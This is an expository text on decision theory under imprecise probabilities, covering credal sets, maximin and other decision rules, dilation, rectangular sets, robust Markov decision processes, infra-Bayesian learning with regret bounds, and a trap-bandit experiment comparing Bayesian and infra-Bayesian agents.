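The algorithm acts only within a trusted distance of the familiar situation. This distance grows as ln T, where T is the planned time horizon. The algorithm divides the trusted region into small cells, tries acting in each, and stops in any cell where the results show that acting is harmful. When inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, its average regret goes to zero as T grows. The agent still learns from real losses, which can be bad, but the limit on distance keeps them from being catastrophic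 over the planned horizon.

The bound is very loose at realistic scales. Always abstaining gives a loss of at most 1 per round. The algorithm's bound beats this only after about 10²⁰ rounds, in two dimensions with constants set to one and no inputs outside the trusted region. Liaw and Plaut also assume that abstaining is safe, which is reasonable for a cleanup script but not for a car in fast traffic.

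*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves a related trade-off for learners that don't know how their inputs are distributed. For any α between 0 and 1, some input sequence forces a learner to make on the order of T^α errors or T^(1−α) unwarranted abstentions over T rounds. With constants set to one and a million rounds, a learner that keeps its errors below about 30 may have to make more than 30,000 unwarranted abstentions.

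## Sets of probabilities and choice over time

An agent that has nobody to ask and no safe way to abstain still has to choose. Its designer may know something about the odds, but not enough to defend a single prior. Imprecise probability replaces the prior with a set of distributions. This works well for a single decision, but over a sequence of decisions the agent can abandon its own earlier plans.

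### Credal sets and betting prices

Suppose a guard program misses 1% of dangerous commands, and backups fail for 1% of them. If the failures are independent, both happen for 0.01% of dangerous commands. If one fault can disable both safeguards, they could fail together as often as 1% of the time, but they might also never fail together. An engineer who doesn't know how the failures are related can conclude only that the rate of joint failure is between 0 and 1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives unknown correlations like this one as a reason to use sets of probabilities.

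A credal set contains every distribution that fits what the designer knows. It is usually closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every weighted average of its members). The lower expectation of a quantity is its smallest expected value under any distribution in the set, and the upper expectation is the largest.

The statistician Peter Walley interpreted these two numbers as betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a repair works, and the chance of success is known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent would buy the ticket for up to $30 and sell it for $70 or more. At prices in between, it would do neither. Bruno de Finetti had ruled this out in his older betting argument for ordinary probability by assuming that anyone unwilling to buy at some price must be willing to sell at it.

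Walley's buying prices still have to be coherent. The agent must be willing to pay at least the smallest amount a gamble could return, and doubling the stakes must double the price. Its price for two gambles together must be at least the sum of its separate prices, and can be much higher. For example, the agent would pay at most $30 for a ticket on success and at most $30 for a ticket on failure, but it would pay up to $100 for both, because together they pay $100 for certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lower expectations of some set of probabilities.

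### One decision under five rules

Suppose the agent has to restore a corrupted database and has time to run only one of two repair tools. The first works with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and any combination is possible. An engineer would get roughly these intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, at 95% confidence for each, if she ran each tool 50 times and saw 25 and 30 successes. With a payoff of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the main decision rules give these answers:

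| Rule | What it looks for | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The highest lower expectation | The second tool, with at least 0.4 |
| Minimax regret | The smallest possible shortfall from the better tool | The first tool 37.5% of the time |
| E-admissibility | Any action that is best under some distribution in the set | Either |
| Maximality | Any action that no single rival beats under every distribution | Either |
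| Bayesian | The highest expected value under one prior | Depends on the prior |

To apply Savage's minimax regret rule, let q be the probability that the agent runs the first tool. The agent's regret is 0.5q if the true chances are 0.3 and 0.8, and 0.3(1 − q) if they are 0.7 and 0.4. The regrets in these two worst cases are equal when q is 0.375, which limits the regret to 0.1875. An agent that can't randomize would run the second tool and have a maximum regret of 0.3. However, randomizing lowers the assured chance of success from 0.4 to about 0.36.

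A Bayesian with a uniform prior over both intervals expects success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 and runs the second tool, while one who has reason to expect 0.65 and 0.5 runs the first.

E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, and Walley's maximality both leave the choice open here, but they can permit different options in other cases. Suppose the agent knows nothing about a coin and can take 40 cents, a free bet that pays $1 on heads, or a free bet that pays $1 on tails. The 40 cents is maximal, since it beats the bet on heads if heads is unlikely and the bet on tails if tails is unlikely. It isn't E-admissible, because whatever the coin's bias, one of the bets is worth at least 50 cents. A software agent using either rule needs a further rule to break ties, and that further rule may determine most of its choices.

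The choice depends on more than the intervals. Suppose both tools do worse on badly corrupted databases, and the second tool's success rate is always 0.1 higher than the first's. The intervals are the same as before, but now the second tool is better under every distribution in the set, and all five rules choose it. A designer who stores only the two intervals can't distinguish this case from the earlier one.

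### The axioms behind the worst case

Savage showed in 1954 that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximized expected utility under a single probability distribution. One of these axioms, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options have the same outcome when some event happens, changing that shared outcome shouldn't affect the choice between them.

Daniel Ellsberg's urn from 1961 is the standard counterexample. It holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Within each pair, the two bets pay the same if the marble is yellow, so this pattern violates the sure-thing principle. No single distribution can produce it either, since the first preference requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the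 opposite. Maximin does produce it, because the worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this behavior in 1989, under the name maxmin expected utility. Their options assign a lottery with known odds to each state of the world. Four of the axioms are conventional:

- The agent can rank all options consistently.
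- Its preferences have no sudden jumps.
- It never prefers an option that is worse in every state.
- It isn't indifferent between everything.

The other two axioms replace the sure-thing principle. With lotteries, the counterpart of that principle is independence, under which mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never changes which is preferred. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same prospects in every state. They add uncertainty aversion, under which an agent indifferent between two options likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either.

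In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on blue and a bet on yellow each have a worst-case winning chance of 0. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a winning chance of exactly 1/3, whatever the mix of blue and yellow balls. Under full independence, the coin toss would be no better than either bet, but uncertainty aversion allows the agent to prefer it.

An agent satisfies all six axioms exactly when it ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions. The theorem describes the agent's preferences and does not show that the set contains the true odds. Supporting that claim requires evidence, such as the engineer's 50 trials of each tool.

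### Learning that widens the range

When new evidence arrives, the usual practice is to update every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. This can make the agent less certain, whatever it learns.

Toss a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias, independently, and let somebody who has seen both report only whether they match. Write x for the second coin's chance of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Before the report, the fair coin has a 1/2 chance of having landed heads. If the report is "match", Bayes' rule gives

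> P(fair coin heads | match) = ½x / (½x + ½(1 − x)) = x.

The agent's probability for the fair coin therefore widens from 1/2 to the interval [0, 1]. If the report is "no match", the probability is 1 − x, which covers the same range. This widening is called dilation.

The philosopher Roger White considers this absurd, because the report seems to carry no information about the fair coin and the agent knows beforehand that its probability will end up as [0, 1]. He asks why the agent should not adopt that range at once. The usual reply is that the report is irrelevant only if x is exactly 1/2. If the second coin lands heads 90% of the time, a match makes it 90% likely that the fair coin landed heads. Each member of the set is also consistent, because under it the probability of heads is equally likely to become x or 1 − x, and these average to 1/2. The two reports also leave the agent with different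 sets, even though the range for heads is the same in both.

Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories, so dilation isn't just an artifact of credal sets. Dilation seems defensible as an account of belief. But an agent that uses maximin acts on the width of the range, so dilation can harm its decisions.

### A plan the agent won't carry out

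Suppose the agent sorts folders as disposable or valuable and loses 1 for each mistake. Two thirds of the folders are disposable. Each also has a red or blue tag, and nobody knows what the colors mean or how common they are. The numbers come from an example in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) that compares a worst-case plan with worst-case choices made after an observation.

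Before looking at the tag, the agent's best plan is to call the folder disposable whatever the color, with an expected loss of 1/3. Then it sees a red tag. Its set includes distributions in which every red folder is valuable and others in which every red folder is disposable, so after updating, the probability that this one is disposable can be anything from 0 to 1. Under maximin, the agent's best choice is now to toss a coin, with an expected loss of 1/2. A blue tag has the same effect.

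Under every distribution in the agent's set, the plan it abandoned loses 1/3 on average, while the coin toss it chose instead loses 1/2. If the agent can foresee this switch, it will accept an extra loss of up to 1/6 per folder to avoid seeing the tag. A Bayesian who maximizes expected utility would never accept a loss to avoid free information, since she can always ignore it.

Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal as a confusion between two games against a bookie who picks the distribution. In the first game, the bookie picks before anyone sees the tag, and the original plan is right throughout. In the second, he picks after seeing the tag, so the information helps him more than it helps the agent, and the coin toss is right throughout. The agent goes wrong by planning for the first game and then acting as if it were in the second. Nobody is choosing the meaning of the tags to harm the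 company, so the first game describes its situation better.

### Sticking to the plan

The most direct remedy is to choose a complete plan at the start and never reconsider it. This gives the lowest worst-case loss any plan can achieve over the original set of probabilities.

The first drawback of committing to a plan is the computation it requires. If the agent makes ten yes-or-no choices and gets a yes-or-no observation before each, it has 2,046 possible observation records to prepare for and about 10⁶¹⁶ deterministic plans to compare. It can't reduce this work with a simple rule such as "always update" or "always ignore", because Grünwald and Halpern show that the best plan sometimes does neither. The second drawback is that a committed agent may do things that look wrong given what it now knows, because the plan also protected it in situations that never arose. An operator would find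 such an agent hard to audit. Infra-Bayesianism achieves similar consistency with a modified update that keeps track of those situations, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele consider both changing the update rule and restricting which sets of probabilities an agent may have. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restricted the sets in 2003, with a condition called rectangularity.

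### Rectangular sets

A set of probabilities is rectangular if it contains every combination of the probabilities of the observations from one member, the updated probabilities after a red tag from another, and those after a blue tag from a third. Adding all the missing combinations makes any set rectangular.

If the set is rectangular, the choices an agent makes after updating form a plan that was also optimal beforehand. If every member of the set also gives every observation a positive probability, the agent never wants to change a plan that was optimal at the start. Epstein and Schneider also proved a converse, that an agent with consistent preferences over time can be represented as using maximin with a rectangular set.

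However, adding these combinations can make the agent lose information. In the folder example, one member of the set makes every red folder valuable and another makes every blue folder valuable. Combining them gives a distribution in which all folders are valuable, which contradicts the known fact that two thirds are disposable. The rectangular set contains every possible distribution. The agent is now consistent, but only because it tosses a coin from the start. Similarly, an agent that expects a report on whether the two coins match would have to stop believing that the fair coin is fair.

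Rectangularity also depends on what the agent will observe. If the folders had no tags, a set containing only "two thirds are disposable" would cause no trouble. The designer therefore has to know in advance what information will arrive and in which order, which is hard for an agent that reads logs and messages all day.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Engineers apply the same idea to long tasks. A robust Markov decision process has states, actions and rewards like an ordinary one, but the agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie in a set. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case return.

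The set can be built from data. If it contains the true transition probabilities with probability 95%, then with at least that probability the chosen policy's true expected return is no lower than its worst-case value over the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) leaves the proof as an exercise. The guarantee requires confidence intervals and fixed transition probabilities, but no prior over worlds.

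For an arbitrary set, computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Grand-Clément proves this by showing that any efficient method could also determine whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once, a problem already known to be hard. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the answer is NP-hard.

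Rectangularity makes the problem manageable. In the strictest version, called sa-rectangularity, the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. The best guaranteed value v(s) of each state s then satisfies

> v(s) = max over actions a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of the expected value, under P, of reward + γ × v(next state).

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible transition probabilities after action a in state s, and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. A program can start from any values and apply this equation repeatedly until the values settle. A looser condition, s-rectangularity, still treats the states separately but allows the actions within a state to share a worst case. Grand-Clément proves that this kind of calculation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting point only if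 the set of transition probabilities, once made convex, is s-rectangular.

Using a rectangular set again discards knowledge. Suppose an agent uses 100 kinds of command once each, and its designer knows that exactly one kind is dangerous, with a 1% chance of destroying data. The true risk for the whole task is 1%. A rectangular set has to include the possibility that all 100 kinds are dangerous, which gives a worst-case risk of 63%.

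A rectangular model can also prevent the agent from benefiting from experience. Grand-Clément's example can be put in terms of two backup services, one of which always works while the other always fails. At every other step the agent picks one, and if the backup works, it gets a reward of 1 on the following step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the guaranteed return depends on what the model allows:

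| What the model allows | Best guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| The same service works throughout, and the agent remembers | 4.29 |
| One service works, but which one can change at each visit | 2.37 |
| Either service, or both, can fail | 0 |

In the first row, the agent picks at random once, sees the result and chooses correctly from then on. In the second, it has to keep picking at random. The s-rectangular calculation also gives this answer, even if the working service never changes. A fixed choice would guarantee nothing there. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) likewise notes that s-rectangular problems can require randomized policies. The third row is the sa-rectangular version. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the general pattern that less conservative sets lead to harder computations.

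### Must credences be sharp?

Adam Elga argued in 2010 that problems with sequences of choices count against imprecise belief itself. In his example, an agent knows it will be offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails. Bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both is a mistake. But each bet on its own has an expected value anywhere from −$10 to $15, so an agent with an imprecise belief seems free to refuse A and then refuse B.

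An agent with a sharp probability p for heads can't make this mistake. Bet A is worth 15 − 25p to it and bet B is worth 25p − 10. These values add up to 5, so at least one bet is worth taking. Elga claimed that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities could rule out refusing both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jacob Chandler and, separately, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich found a kind of decision rule that forbids refusing both bets, and that Elga conceded the point in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply that this kind of rule has odd consequences in other problems, and they defend rules that merely permit refusing both.

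A maximin agent avoids the mistake if it looks ahead. Once it holds bet A, adding B turns a possible loss of $10 into a certain gain of $5, so it will take B. Knowing this, it takes A. E-admissibility does worse. It rules out refusing both bets as a complete plan, since taking both is better by $5 under every distribution. But when applied one step at a time, it permits the agent to refuse A in the hope of winning on B, and then to refuse B as well.

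Elga's argument therefore shows that an agent with a credal set shouldn't judge each offer in isolation, but not that credences must be sharp. The folder example is a stronger objection to maximin because looking ahead isn't enough there. The agent can foresee that it will toss a coin after reading the tag, but unless it can bind itself to the plan, it can only pay not to read it.

### Why a vacuous set never learns

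Someone who wants no prior might give the agent the vacuous set, which contains every distribution. The agent then learns nothing from any finite amount of ordinary evidence.

Take two hypotheses about a software agent. Either it never destroys data, or it does so once in 1,000 actions. Let x be the prior probability of the dangerous hypothesis. After 10,000 clean actions, its posterior probability is

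> Lx / (Lx + 1 − x),

where L = 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000045. For most priors the danger is now negligible. But a prior of 99.995% still leaves it at about 50%, and priors even closer to 100% leave it as high as one likes. If x can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the posterior. More trials only push the stubborn priors closer to 100%, and the vacuous set contains those too. Under maximin, the agent still looks exactly as dangerous as it did before the first test.

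The zero-failure bound does use the same record. Its upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 excludes the dangerous hypothesis. The bound needs no prior because its 95% confidence describes how often the procedure gives a correct limit, not the probability that the limit is correct for this particular agent.

Walley accepted that a vacuous set stays vacuous and recommended sets that are close to vacuous instead. The exact boundary greatly affects what the designer can conclude. If the designer caps the prior probability of danger at 99%, the posterior probability of danger after 10,000 clean actions is at most 0.45%. With a cap of 99.9% it is at most 4.3%, and with 99.99% it is at most 31%. Susanna Rinard goes further than Walley and argues that the vacuous set is never a legitimate state of belief.

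Another proposal is to discard any prior that made the observed data too unlikely. Discarding those that gave the clean record a probability below 1% has almost the same effect as a cap of 99%. But the designer has to choose this cutoff too, and a lower one would bring back the stubborn priors.

Evidence alone may not supply a suitable boundary for the set either. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder argues that belief inertia is quite a general problem for those who want the set to include every distribution compatible with the evidence. For rare disasters, the designer's choice of which extreme priors to leave out can matter more than 10,000 tests.

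## Infra-Bayesianism: learning with sets of probabilities

A designer who replaces a prior with a single credal set has to choose its size carefully, because an agent with the vacuous set never learns and a narrow set may exclude the true distribution. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, treats each of many credal sets as a separate hypothesis, and the agent learns which ones it can rely on.

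Infra-Bayesianism is motivated by the fact that realizability fails when an agent is smaller than its world. The company's servers also run other programs, and people use the servers in ways that depend on what the agent does. An exact model would have to include all of this and the agent itself, so it can't fit inside the agent. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes the resulting problem as learning when the agent does not or cannot consider the true environment possible at the start.

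The problem also arises in simple games. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a game in which Alice and Bob each assume the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to the class itself. If Bob plays a strategy outside the class, Alice's assumption about him is false. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, and nobody has yet found a general and natural class that avoids it.

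An agent can know something about a world it can't model. For example, it may be unable to predict which files people will create, but it could still learn that a backup service restores files at least 70% of the time, whatever people do.

### Hypotheses as partial constraints

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action a, whereas an ordinary hypothesis assigns each action a single probability distribution over outcomes. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) builds a learning problem on this idea, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends it to a much wider range of problems.

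An environment is consistent with M if the distribution of outcomes lies in M(a) in every round, after every possible history. Within that limit, the environment can change over time, react to the agent or work against it. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer usually supplies the set and the agent only has to plan, whereas here the agent also has to learn which sets are correct.

Suppose the agent restores one file per round with either of two backup services. Under one hypothesis, service A works with probability at least 0.7 and service B with any probability from 0 to 1. This hypothesis is true if A's success rate varies between 0.7 and 0.95 from day to day, however B behaves. The weaker hypothesis that A works with probability at least 0.6 is then also true, so the agent isn't looking for a single correct hypothesis.

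Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them. But the people in the house may react to the robot's earlier behavior in ways that are hard to predict, so the designer can offer only a set of probabilities for what they will do.

### An update that keeps the agent to its plan

An agent that updates each distribution by Bayes' rule and then applies maximin can abandon a good plan. In the tagged folders example, the agent tossed a coin instead of calling every folder disposable.

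Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by changing the update. Aryal and colleagues represent the agent's beliefs as a set of affine measures. Each is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is a number called the offset. If f is the reward from a complete history, the pair gives a plan the value

> λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

The agent judges a plan by the lowest value that any pair in the set gives it. When it observes an event, it changes each pair to

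> (λμ restricted to the event, b + λ × expected reward from the histories that the event rules out).

The update drops the ruled-out histories, as Bayes' rule would, but doesn't rescale each distribution to total one. The restricted measure's smaller total still shows how probable the observation was under μ. The offset keeps the reward the plan would have earned if the agent had seen something else. A final step shifts and rescales all the values together, which doesn't change the plans' ranking.

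Let the agent earn 1 for each folder it sorts correctly, and suppose it sees a red tag. The table shows two distributions from its set, before the final rescaling:

| After a red tag | Red folders disposable, blue ones valuable | Red folders valuable, blue ones disposable | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining weight | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| Offset | 0 | 2/3 | |
| Value of "disposable" | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
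| Value of "valuable" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Value of a coin toss | 1/3 | 5/6 | 1/3 |

Calling blue folders disposable would have earned 0 in the first distribution and 2/3 in the second, so those are the offsets. The other distributions in the set don't change the last column, so the agent calls the folder disposable, as planned. It also keeps the information that two thirds of folders are disposable, which it lost when the designer made the set rectangular.

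The drawback is that the updated set depends on the reward function and on what the agent would have done with a blue tag, whereas a Bayesian's beliefs about a folder depend on neither. An engineer therefore can't read the updated set simply as a description of what the agent believes about folders.

When the set contains a single affine measure with scale 1 and no offset, the new rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four two-armed bandit problems, where a Bayesian agent and an infra-Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses and random seeds behaved identically. The update is linear, so a program only has to track the corner points of the set.

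### Regret against a guaranteed value

Let f^M(a) be the lowest expected reward that action a can have under hypothesis M. The largest of these numbers over all actions is the maximin value of M, the reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew M. Appel and Kosoy define regret over T rounds as

> T × (maximin value of M) − the agent's expected total reward,

in the worst environment consistent with M. They look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than T for every hypothesis in the class.

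In the backup example, the agent has to average about 0.7 in the long run. Suppose service B works 95% of the time. If no hypothesis in the class gives B a useful lower limit, the agent can ignore B forever without regret. But if the class contains the hypothesis that B works at least 90% of the time, that hypothesis is true too, and the agent has to average about 0.9. Low regret on every hypothesis means doing about as well as the best guarantee that any true hypothesis provides.

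The best action in hindsight would be a more demanding comparator, but too demanding for long tasks. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem that regret against it can grow exponentially with the length of a task. For example, suppose each task is a combination lock with 20 yes-or-no steps, and the environment gives a reward of 1 for one secret sequence of answers and 0 for all others. The best policy in hindsight earns 1 every time, but an agent that doesn't know the secret has about a million sequences to try and will fail about half a million tasks on average before it succeeds.

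A hypothesis that allows this environment will usually also allow one that never gives any reward. The hypothesis then has a maximin value of 0, so the agent has no regret. The guarantee is achievable in this case because the agent can meet it without getting any reward.

The new comparator isn't needed when there are only a few actions. In each round, an action's expected reward is at least its guaranteed value, so an algorithm that competes with the best fixed action also competes with the maximin value. Kosoy and Pathak note that EXP3 is good enough for a finite list of actions. The newer theory is for problems with too many actions to try each one.

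It also doesn't protect against irreversible errors. A hypothesis has to hold after every history, so "service A works at least 70% of the time" fails if the agent can destroy A's backups. In the results for long tasks, each task starts afresh. Kosoy deals with irreversible errors separately, in delegative reinforcement learning, where the agent can hand decisions to an adviser.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

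A learning agent should pick actions that either earn a good reward or reveal which hypotheses are false. The decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and co-authors introduced in 2021, measures how well an agent can do this in the hardest case. Appel and Kosoy extend the coefficient to hypotheses made of credal sets.

They start with a one-way distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ:

> D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν).

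Here D(μ, ν) is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The one-way distance is zero whenever Ψ lies inside Φ. For example, an estimate that service A works exactly 80% of the time is at distance zero from the hypothesis that it works at least 70% of the time, because 80% is within the hypothesis's range.

Let M̄ be the agent's current estimate of how the environment behaves, and let p be the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. One version of the coefficient is

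> dec(γ) = min over p of max over M of [maximin value of M − average of f^M̄(a) − γ × average of D²(M̄(a) → M(a))],

where both averages are over actions a drawn from p. The first two terms give the agent's shortfall from what M guarantees, if its estimate is right. The last term is a credit for information, because a large distance means that the outcomes would soon show M to be false. The number γ sets how much reward the agent will give up for that information. If the coefficient is small, some mix of actions either costs little or teaches the agent a lot, whichever hypothesis is true.

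To get a regret bound, Appel and Kosoy choose the best γ for a given level of estimation error ε:

> dec_ε = min over γ > 0 of [max(dec(γ), 0) + γε²].

With the largest such value over all possible estimates, regret over T rounds is at most

> 2T × dec_ε + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T).

β bounds the total squared error of the agent's estimates, and α bounds the total amount by which they overstate its rewards. Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If dec_ε shrinks in proportion to ε, the first term grows as √(βT). Since β usually grows only logarithmically, regret then grows roughly as √T.

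The estimates come from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits when the hypothesis is true and the market's odds conflict with it. Total wealth is fixed, so a bettor with a true hypothesis can't keep winning, and therefore the odds can't keep conflicting with that hypothesis. For N hypotheses, β is at most ln(2N/δ). With a million hypotheses and δ = 0.05, this is about 17.5.

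The market also needs a pessimistic bettor, who profits when the odds overstate the reward. Suppose service A works 80% of the time and the market's estimate is 90%. The bettor who believes A works at least 70% of the time has no reason to bet against that estimate, so a pessimistic bettor has to correct it.

The bettors' starting wealth acts as a prior. As with PAC-Bayes bounds, a poor prior loosens the bound without making it false, provided the true hypothesis gets some wealth. Cutting a true hypothesis's share of that wealth by a factor of 1,000 adds only about 7 to β.

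The coefficient also identifies problems that no algorithm can learn at a useful rate. If dec_ε shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep its worst-case regret on the order of T^a for any a < 1. The theory is less precise about how quickly an agent can learn. If dec_ε shrinks as √ε, for example, the upper bound on regret grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound only as √T.

### The missing efficient algorithm

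Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to two kinds of problem. One is robust linear bandits, where each hypothesis consists of linear equations that the outcome probabilities must satisfy. Regret grows as Z√(WT), where Z is the dimension of the hypothesis class and W is the number of equations, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the problem's geometry. Kosoy's earlier bound had Z² in place of Z.

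The second problem is tabular robust reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeats a task with finitely many states and actions and an unknown set of possible transitions. With S states, A actions and H steps per task, regret over T tasks is at most about H√(S³AT), for suitably scaled rewards. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3).

The new bound is better than the older one only in runs longer than about 40 million tasks, assuming ten states, four actions, ten steps and all constants set to one. At that point, both bounds are about 0.1 per task.

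Neither result comes with an efficient algorithm. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak provided one for a special case of robust linear bandits, in which the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball. It runs in polynomial time, and its regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

The algorithm stores what it has learned as an ellipsoid of plausible combinations of actions and average outcomes. It gives each action an optimistic score, based on the worst outcome that is reasonably close to the ellipsoid, and repeats the action with the highest score. When the average result falls clearly outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. It makes only about log T enlargements, and each adds about √T to the regret. Kosoy and Pathak had proved a bound of T^(2/3), mostly by themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T.

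Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard. One is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. Another is letting the actions form a general shape with flat faces. In both cases, even finding the best action for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is hard. Whether an efficient algorithm exists for tabular robust reinforcement learning remains open.

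### The trap-bandit experiment

Aryal and colleagues tested a small infra-Bayesian agent on a bandit problem with a possible catastrophe. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm also sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. The reported regrets imply that this happens in 1% of pulls and that each run has 100 pulls.

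The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky. Some were greedy, always choosing the arm with the highest expected reward. Others used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. The infra-Bayesian agent had the same prior as the others over which arm was better, but did not assign a probability to the world being risky. It judged each action by the worse of the two cases, risky or not.

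| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
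| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Regret here is the expected loss compared with the best policy for the actual world. In a risky world, each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to regret on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it once. The greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior typically pulled it about 64 times. Its catastrophe rate of 65% is close to the 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls, which suggests that it usually kept pulling until a catastrophe occurred.

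In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret. A median regret of 39.6 therefore means that the infra-Bayesian agent used the worse arm in 99 of 100 pulls. Those pulls could not make it less cautious, because they reveal nothing about a trap on the other arm. Its regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of pulls, which Aryal and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

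In mostly safe worlds, this caution lost more than it saved. The Bayesian agents' catastrophe rate of 1.5% corresponds to an average loss of 15 per run, while the infra-Bayesian agent gave up about 39. A company that really valued a catastrophe at −1,000 would do better with a Bayesian agent in those worlds.

The wrong prior in the experiment was also extreme. Once a greedy Bayesian knows which arm gives a reward more often, it gains 0.4 from each pull of that arm in a safe world and loses 10 to the trap in a risky one. It therefore avoids that arm whenever it gives the risky world a probability above 4%. The experiment shows that infra-Bayesianism can protect against a badly overconfident prior, but a moderately cautious prior, such as 50% on the risky world, would also have worked.

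The designers also chose to treat only the uncertainty about the trap as worst-case, and kept an ordinary prior for everything else. They knew the trap was the one danger because they had built it into the problem. The designer of a real agent would have to make the same choice without knowing where the danger lies.

### Pessimism and the prior that remains

A common objection is that an agent shouldn't choose its actions based on the worst case. Anyone might have a stroke in the next minute, but people don't plan their day around it. Kosoy replies that the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. One of its hypotheses can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this limit holds.

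The reply depends on a feature that infra-Bayesianism shares with ordinary Bayesianism, a prior over hypotheses. If hypothesis i has prior weight wᵢ, the value of a plan before any observations is

> the sum over i of wᵢ × (the plan's lowest expected reward under hypothesis i).

The agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis but averages across hypotheses. A hypothesis under which every plan does equally badly adds the same amount to every plan's value, so it has no effect on the choice. This solves the problem that hopeless worlds cause for minimax loss.

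Suppose the company's agent can keep a server running or shut it down. Under a normal hypothesis, running the server is worth 1. Under a hostile hypothesis, anything could happen to a running server, and the worst outcome is worth 0. Shutting the server down is worth 0.2 either way. An agent that took the worst case over both hypotheses would shut the server down. An infra-Bayesian agent that gives the hostile hypothesis a weight of 1% values running the server at 0.99, so it keeps it running.

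Kosoy also defends worst-case reasoning within each hypothesis because it makes a guarantee possible. If the agent can learn the class of hypotheses and the true environment satisfies one of them, the agent's long-run reward is at least what that hypothesis guarantees. Judging each hypothesis by its best case would not give this guarantee.

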